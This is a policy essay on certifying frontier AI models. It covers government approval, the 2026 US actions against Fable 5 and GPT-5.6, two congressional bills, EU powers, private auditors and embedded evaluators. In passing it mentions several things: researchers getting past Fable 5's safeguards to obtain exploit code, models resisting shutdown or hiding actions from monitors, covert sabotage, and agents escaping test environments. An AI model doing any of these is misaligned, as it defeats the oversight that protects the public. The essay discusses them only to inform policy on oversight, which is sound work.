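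People who live near a proposed plant can ask for a hearing, usually before a board of one lawyer and two technical experts. The applicant has the burden of proof at the hearing too. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court. Once the plant is running, NRC inspectors work there permanently.

Government certification takes time. The NRC took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Even the FDA's one year would be too long for most AI models. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra three months later, in October.

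### Where the comparison with AI fails

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's method "approval regulation", in which the government requires a minimum amount of experimentation and grants a licence based at least partly on the results. They argue that simply copying this method would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

First, the regulated product is hard to define. A drug is a particular substance at a particular dose for a particular illness, but a developer can change what a model does by giving it a new tool, and customers use it for purposes that nobody listed in an application for approval.

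They also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. The FDA can estimate the rate of common side effects from a trial with 3,000 patients, but no comparable trial can measure how often a model will help cause a catastrophe. The NRC has a similar problem with rare accidents, but it can rely on engineers' calculations about well-understood physics. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how a language model will behave.

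AI can also harm people who never used the model, such as the victims of a hacker it helped. In this respect it is more like a nuclear reactor than a drug, which mostly endangers the patient who takes it.

Several companies may share the work of building an AI service. For example, one trains the model, another connects it to company files, and a third sells the finished service. An agency that approved only the first company's work could miss a danger that the second one added.

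Government approval would work best for a model that one company runs on its own servers for stated uses, if testers know how to measure its danger. Hacking ability is fairly measurable, because testers can see whether a model breaks into a practice network. Covert sabotage by the model is much harder to test for, and open weights make the problem of shared work nearly unmanageable.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could overcome some of the difficulties by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving their tests. An agency could start with the power to demand access to models and test them, then gain the power to refuse their release once its tests had proved reliable. But a dangerous model could arrive during the years the agency was still learning.

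### The order of 2 June

The Trump administration began with testing alone. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.

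The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as covered. The definition does not depend on risks from biological weapons or loss of control. Developers can also work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The length of the review was a compromise. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

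The president needed little legal authority for this because he was only inviting companies to take part. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It also gives nobody rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose review took too long would have nothing to appeal and could only leave the program.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary review would have gaps if major developers declined to join or if 30 days was too short to find a danger. The order also relied on existing budgets, so it was unclear who would pay for some of the new work.

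### The order that switched off Fable 5

Ten days later the government used compulsion. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, after US officials, AISI and private testers had spent weeks looking for ways past Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, it switched off both models for everyone.

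Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the danger was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, and that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. It later tested eight other models, some much less capable, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had been unwilling to address the problem and had lost the government's trust.

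The order's legal authority was doubtful. Lutnick relied on export-control law, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in his letter. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order applied to every foreigner in the world, although the second ground is limited to particular countries and uses.

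Export law may not cover the use of a chatbot. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its sponsors think Commerce lacks this power. Commerce could answer that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that argument and still finds the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

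The government had published no criteria for shutting down a model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no other department had to approve the letter. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's model-testing body, as the place that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers may not have supported the shutdown, though outsiders can't tell without a published finding.

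Anthropic had no clear way to appeal either, and negotiated instead. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company also agreed to cooperate on future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

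A customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge federal agencies, so Legion can't easily argue that the decision was merely unreasonable. Commerce also lifted the controls a week after the suit began, which may leave a judge with nothing to decide.

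The order did get a hole in the safeguards fixed in under three weeks. A statute could allow the same speed and still require the government to give its reasons. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6

OpenAI got a request instead of an order. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. SAN reports that the request came from two White House offices and that Lutnick pressed Altman to get other agencies' agreement before even this limited launch.

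OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. OpenAI executives told WIRED they couldn't share how the White House was deciding (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). A hospital or bank that was refused would not have known what to change, and no one described a way to appeal.

Officials had no published legal power to demand this, and OpenAI could in theory have refused. But the officials asked two weeks after switching off its competitor's best models. Kessler later made the threat fairly plain when a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The law firm HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review can be in these circumstances.

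OpenAI complied but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, after what it called a green light from the government. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

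The preview lasted 13 days, far less than any FDA review. But it was a form of pre-release approval without certification, because the officials mainly decided who could have the model and nobody published a finding that its safeguards were adequate.

### The lawsuit over the review rules

The administration says it finished the voluntary framework by 1 August, but it has described the contents only in general terms. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal offices on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies take part and what legal basis the framework has (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In its complaint, it called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Berg (*Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, 2026).

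The White House replied that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret. A spokesperson added that officials might not publish even the unclassified material, TechRadar reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found on its AI framework. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the government's list of them. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners were cleared for early access to a model. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners more than two months after GPT-5.6 went public.

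On legal authority, the government pointed to a draft of the executive order from May, which it also withheld. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether the government may keep the records secret.

Secrecy is reasonable for some of this material. A published list of hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them, and a description of an unfixed bypass would help attackers. Neither is a reason to keep a developer's customers from knowing how long a review lasts, what kinds of danger officials consider, or how to contest a refusal. The Atlantic Council similarly accepts that some technical details may stay classified, but wants the government to publish the criteria that expose a company to restriction.

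### Two bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving an agency clearer powers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The details of that bill below come mainly from Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, and the fines from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

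| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them |
| Trigger | The developer wants to deploy the model | An incident, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage by unintended conduct |
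| Deciding body | Department of Energy | Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency |
| Effect | No deployment unless the developer takes part in government testing | Orders to limit, suspend or shut down the system |
| Fines | At least $1 million a day | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| Status | Introduced in the Senate, not enacted | Introduced in the House, not enacted |

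The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires less than pre-release approval would. A developer would have to join the testing program and hand over what the department asks for, including the model's weights. If the tests went badly, the department would write a report, but the developer could still release the model. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within about a year, so the bill resembles the learning stage that Carpenter and Ezell describe.

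The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security block a model. The department would have to match its order to the danger, for example by first requiring the company to disable one ability, and the company could ask for a review. This process is much clearer than the one Anthropic got in June. But the reported triggers mostly concern a model that misbehaves on its own. The sponsors cited Fable 5 as a reason for the bill, yet a bypass that lets people misuse an obedient model does not clearly fit any of those triggers. The revenue test could also exempt a new model that has not yet earned anything, depending on how officials count revenue.

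If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will. The Commission should therefore often know about a model before its release, which an agency would need in order to block one.

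The Commission can demand documents. If they aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

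None of this amounts to pre-release approval. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send the Commission a safety report on each such model by about the time of release, but they can put the model on sale before the Commission responds.

The Commission's powers still compare well with Lutnick's letter on all three points. They rest on a statute written for AI models, the statute states the grounds for acting, and a company knows which court to go to. But the Commission would probably take longer than Commerce did, since it would normally gather evidence and hear the company first. It also controls access only in Europe, so someone elsewhere could still use a model it withdrew to attack a European hospital.

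### Expertise against political pressure

An agency's main advantage over a court is that the same staff would examine every developer's models, so they could notice that one company's tests were much weaker than another's and apply one standard to both. Legislators, who answer to voters, would set that standard, whereas a judge in a nuisance case has to work one out from words like "unreasonable".

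The US government showed little of this consistency in 2026. It sent Anthropic a private letter and made a request to OpenAI. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy this way instead of through rules that apply to everyone. An agency with a statute might behave better, but this record is a reason to write the statute carefully.

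Established agencies also face political pressure. In December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA when it was ready to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge reversed her decision in 2013, finding it politically motivated. He could do so because he was able to compare her decision with the FDA's scientific criteria and written record. A judge reviewing the Fable 5 order would have had no such criteria or record to use.

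Giving the decision to a commission whose members serve fixed terms provides some protection. The NRC works this way, but President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in 2025, four years before his term was due to end.

An agency can also grow too close to the industry. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and Congress split it partly because of that conflict. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm against the nearly unanimous view of its outside advisers, and congressional investigators later criticised how closely its staff had worked with the manufacturer. CAISI could face a similar risk. To end the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic offered to have technical staff work alongside government evaluators and to give the government a large amount of computing power. Those resources would help a small agency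 but also make it depend on a company it had to judge.

CAISI does need help. The Atlantic Council describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director. Fees would be better than gifts, as long as every developer paid them under a fixed schedule. A $20 million fee for each frontier model would be about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and could pay for a sizeable team. The government would still struggle to match industry salaries, and a certifier with too few experts would have to choose between long delays and superficial reviews.

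The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI test models and that the export-control bureau be allowed to restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence, and two sets of congressional committees would see the finding within 48 hours. This would make it harder for a senior official to punish a company without technical grounds. The think tank also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share can lead to a shutdown. That problem is serious if the program is voluntary, but less so if the law requires companies to share.

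### Whether federal action could displace state schemes

The June order does not stop California, New York or Florida from requiring a certificate. A president generally needs an act of Congress, or a regulation based on one, to override a state's law, and this order only created a voluntary program.

Congress could override state laws directly. A bipartisan discussion draft that circulated around the time of the order would temporarily displace some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's court challenge to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

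If Congress created an approval agency without mentioning state law, judges would have to decide which state laws remained in force. Their rulings on drugs and nuclear reactors have varied. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but it let California halt new plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste, because the state's reasons were economic. In 2014 a federal judge blocked Massachusetts from banning Zohydro, an opioid painkiller that the FDA had approved.

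Suits for damages have a better chance. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost her arm sue a drug company under state law, even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. But Congress had explicitly limited state requirements for medical devices, and the Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that FDA approval of a device blocks many such suits.

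By analogy, a federal certificate for a model would probably override a state order, like the one Florida wants, that kept the model off the market until somebody else approved it. People harmed by the model might still be able to claim damages. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would leave states more room to regulate, because a developer could both take part in federal testing and obey a state's certification rule.

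Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying whether states may demand more than the federal certifier does. Developers would prefer one certifier to fifty. But if states could not add requirements, no state could block a model that an understaffed or politically controlled federal agency had wrongly approved.

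## Accredited private auditors as certifiers

A government that can't hire enough specialists to inspect a product can supervise private firms that do the inspecting. In the European Union, for example, private companies called notified bodies decide whether a manufacturer may sell pacemakers or breast implants. A state could treat frontier models the same way, and in 2026 Illinois and California passed laws that contain parts of such a scheme.

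### From accreditation to certificate

A complete scheme would have five steps:

1. A public authority adopts a standard, with required tests and pass marks.
2. The authority accredits auditors after checking their staff, methods, finances and ties to developers.
3. An accredited auditor assesses a developer's safety protocol and model against the standard.
4. The auditor grants or refuses a certificate, and the law gives that decision some effect.
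5. The authority re-checks part of the auditor's work and withdraws accreditation from auditors who do it badly.

Under an accreditation system, officials assess audit firms, which then assess the models. This takes fewer specialists than having officials test every model, but the authority still needs enough of them to recognise bad audits when it re-checks the firms' work. If it never re-checks, developers will tend to hire the least demanding auditor.

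In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving private regulators even more of the work. The government would set only the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate. Licensed private regulators would write their own rules for achieving those outcomes and compete for customers, and every developer would have to hire one. The government would revoke the licence of a regulator whose customers kept missing the targets. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce cheaper and cleverer methods than an agency would find, and private regulators could also pay salaries closer to the industry's.

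The idea works best when officials can count the outcome, as they can with crashes per million miles for self-driving cars. But even under a careless regulator, years could pass without a biological attack carried out with a frontier model's help, and the government would discover the carelessness only after the first one. The government could instead set targets for warning signs, such as how often agents escape from test environments, but then officials would again be writing much of the standard.

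### Permission, protection or publicity

If a developer needs a certificate to release a model, the auditor has the power of a licensing agency. An American law would probably have to let officials overrule the auditor. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program that a private company helps to run, partly because the company answers to the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the final decisions. Letting developers appeal to the accrediting authority would provide similar oversight and also help a developer whose auditor had made a mistake.

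Dean Ball proposed giving certification a milder effect in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could voluntarily seek certification from government-authorised private bodies, and those that obtained it would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Developers could still release uncertified models, and nobody would have to prove in court that a release was dangerous.

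A developer would seek the certificate if the lawsuits it expected to avoid would cost more than meeting the standard. A company that expected few successful lawsuits would have little reason to join, however dangerous its models were. The protection also weakens liability where it works best, for harms that a company could pay for. Ball's proposal therefore trades a good deal of deterrence against ordinary harms for better safeguards against catastrophes. That may be worthwhile if the standard is strict, but victims of ordinary misuse would lose a source of compensation. A legislature could reduce their loss by having certification create only a presumption that the developer had been careful, which a victim could rebut with evidence.

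A certificate could also have no legal effect and only make the auditor's findings public, leaving customers, investors and insurers to decide how to respond. This works reasonably well if the danger is to the customers. But if an auditor criticises a model's safeguards against biological weapons, a bank that uses the model to write software has little reason to switch.

### What Illinois and California require

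Neither state makes a model's release depend on an audit.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, as long as neither has a financial interest in the other and the payment doesn't depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but no official has to confirm it.

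The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and send the redacted copy to the state. Even if the report finds serious failures to comply, the developer can keep selling its models and immediately release another.

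The report could still help the attorney general, who can sue a developer for breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whether the developer breaks its framework or skips the audit. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in $3 million in about 24 minutes. Damage to a company's reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

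California has done roughly the opposite, with the state vetting auditors but not requiring anyone to hire them. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which Governor Newsom approved on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide how to suspend them for conflicts of interest, poor security or misleading reports. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations as a condition of developing or deploying a model.

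In a lawsuit over harm from a model, SB 813 makes an audit to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could therefore treat a good audit as strong evidence of care or give it little weight. The original bill offered developers much more. According to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models for renewable three-year terms. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that might have protected developers of certified models from liability, which is close to Ball's idea.

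Legislators also narrowed what the auditors would examine. A version that the California Assembly analysed included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks for compliance with the law. The enacted definition covers only the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

California's other new law, Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who wants to sell an audit of an AI company's compliance with state law must first join a public registry. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from assessing systems they helped build. A person who worked for a company on the matter under audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors must also list anything they could not check, which should make it harder for a company to present a narrow audit as a thorough one.

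Registration is a much weaker check than accreditation. The auditor describes its own methods, and the agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed an earlier draft, told legislators that objective standards for judging auditors did not yet exist and that a registry without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. Her objection was reasonable, although SB 813 now requires the state to start writing criteria. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme. If fees from 50 auditors had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year, which is a lot for a small nonprofit.

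Legislators also weakened one of AB 1405's protections. The earlier text barred auditors from taking a job at the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The restriction in the enacted law ends with the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating with the developer right afterward. Developers employ most of the experts in the field and pay them very well, so the hope of being hired could make an auditor more lenient.

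| Law | Does the state vet auditors? | Must large developers have an audit? | Does release depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | Yes, if they apply for designation | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | No, it only registers them | No | No |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

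Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls and monitoring "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Since the company decides what is intended, this is again closer to a compliance audit than to certification. Business Standard notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

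The accord created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company whose auditor found serious faults could release its model anyway, although the auditor would report to the board committee, which is supposed to ensure that the faults are fixed. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to put these steps into law later, which would make it awkward for any of them to argue then that outside audits were unworkable.

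### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies' promises go further than the accord in one respect. In September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour and hopes to do embedded evaluation itself. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. They could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose earlier. Many dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and nobody can discover that by sending questions to a finished model.

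Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had started work. The team has six people, who have company computers and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can use internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, but they may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what they cover.

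Other evaluators get less favorable terms than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, is in a lower tier and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR's terms are better than they might have been, but Anthropic agreed to them voluntarily and could presumably offer worse ones to the next evaluator.

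OpenAI's agreements with four assessors in November seem more limited. thezvi calls the four good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October believe they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), though OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Evaluators with access to the company's offices and systems will still miss a good deal if employees won't talk to them.

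Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but its consultants still have a reason to protect the partnership. An agency applying AB 1405, which bans relationships that would impair an auditor's independence, might well reject Accenture.

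### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to have a yearly audit by a state-approved private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

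They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the experiment changed several things at once over two years:

- It assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant couldn't reward or punish them.
- Independent engineers went back to some plants soon afterwards and repeated the auditor's measurements.
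- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the re-checks found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which suggests that auditors chose them to show compliance. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the change in incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

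The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. They had good reason to, because the regulator could shut a plant down. If a truthful audit had led only to a published summary, as it does in Illinois, the plants might have ignored it.

The state had approved all the auditors in Gujarat, including those who made up numbers, so accreditation alone did not ensure honest audits. Illinois and California both forbid paying an auditor according to its findings, but a developer that chooses its own auditor can still reward a lenient one by rehiring it.

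The experiment has limits as a guide to AI. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. A lottery also needs a reasonable number of interchangeable auditors, and only a few groups can evaluate a frontier model. The main difference is that an engineer can measure the dust in a chimney again and get a true answer, while no instrument can settle a disagreement between two teams about whether a model would sabotage its developer.

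A public authority could re-check some of an auditor's work by having a second team repeat the hacking tests or jailbreak attempts. It could also plant faults in a practice model and see how many the auditor finds without being told what they are. Paying auditors centrally is easier, since the authority could collect the fee from developers and pass it on. One developer, Anthropic, has proposed a state-run fund to pay for audits.

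### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. But it lets approved employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf, and it delegated a large part of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. During development, Boeing made the plane's MCAS flight-control software far more powerful than it had first described. A 2020 congressional investigation found that key FAA staff did not know enough about the change, and that Boeing had played down the software so that airlines wouldn't have to retrain their pilots in a simulator. In a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees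 who did this work for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

Boeing's certifiers worked for Boeing, so their failure is weak evidence about outside auditors. It is stronger evidence against letting a developer's own safety team sign the certificate, and perhaps a warning about embedded evaluators who come to depend on the company for all their information. The certifiers had examined an earlier, weaker version of MCAS, which shows why changes to a product have to go back to the certifier. An AI developer may likewise regard giving a certified agent wider permissions as a minor update.

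### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Roughly 300,000 or more women received PIP implants before France took them off the market in 2010.

PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company that PIP chose and paid. TÜV's main task was to check PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures and paperwork. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave the staff time to hide the industrial silicone. It never tested the implants or examined PIP's purchasing records. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

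In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled in her case that a notified body had to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records only if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. EU law has since required unannounced inspections.

The same thing could happen with a frontier model. An auditor would be doing roughly what TÜV did if it only read a developer's safety protocol, interviewed people the developer had selected and checked that every form had a signature. An AI auditor should be able to arrive unannounced, choose its own sample of computing logs and test the model that customers use. Illinois gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, but it also lets the developer restrict their notes and require them to read documents on its premises. Those precautions protect trade secrets, but they could also make it easy for a dishonest company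 to control what the auditor sees.

These two cases are better evidence of how delegated certification fails than of how often it fails, because they are famous for having gone so badly. Flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated work to manufacturers, and notified bodies have approved many devices that did no harm.

### Finding enough competent auditors

CNBC describes AI evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", because nobody has worked out a business model for them. A law requiring certificates would create one, as financial regulation did for accountants, but training the auditors would take longer than passing the law.

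In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. They would spend most of their time reading internal documents and still miss things. Krell sells security services, so he has some interest in larger audits, but the arithmetic supports him. If assessing one model and its protocol properly took 20 people three months, that team could assess four models a year. Five developers that each released four models a year would require 100 auditors for the releases alone, not counting surprise visits, renewals or internal deployment.

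Lawmakers could start with fewer auditors by requiring certificates only for models above a capability threshold. They could also split the work among specialists, with SecureBio examining the tests for biological weapons and a security company trying to steal the decoy weights. Someone would then have to be responsible for the whole audit, because a fault could fall outside what each specialist reviewed.

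### What the auditor has to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy research head Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. If auditors stated the level, the public could judge how much to rely on their approval. TÜV's visits to PIP would have ranked near the bottom because they depended on the company's honesty. A certificate permitting the release of a very dangerous model should require assurance near the highest level, but nobody yet knows how to provide that for a frontier developer at a reasonable cost.

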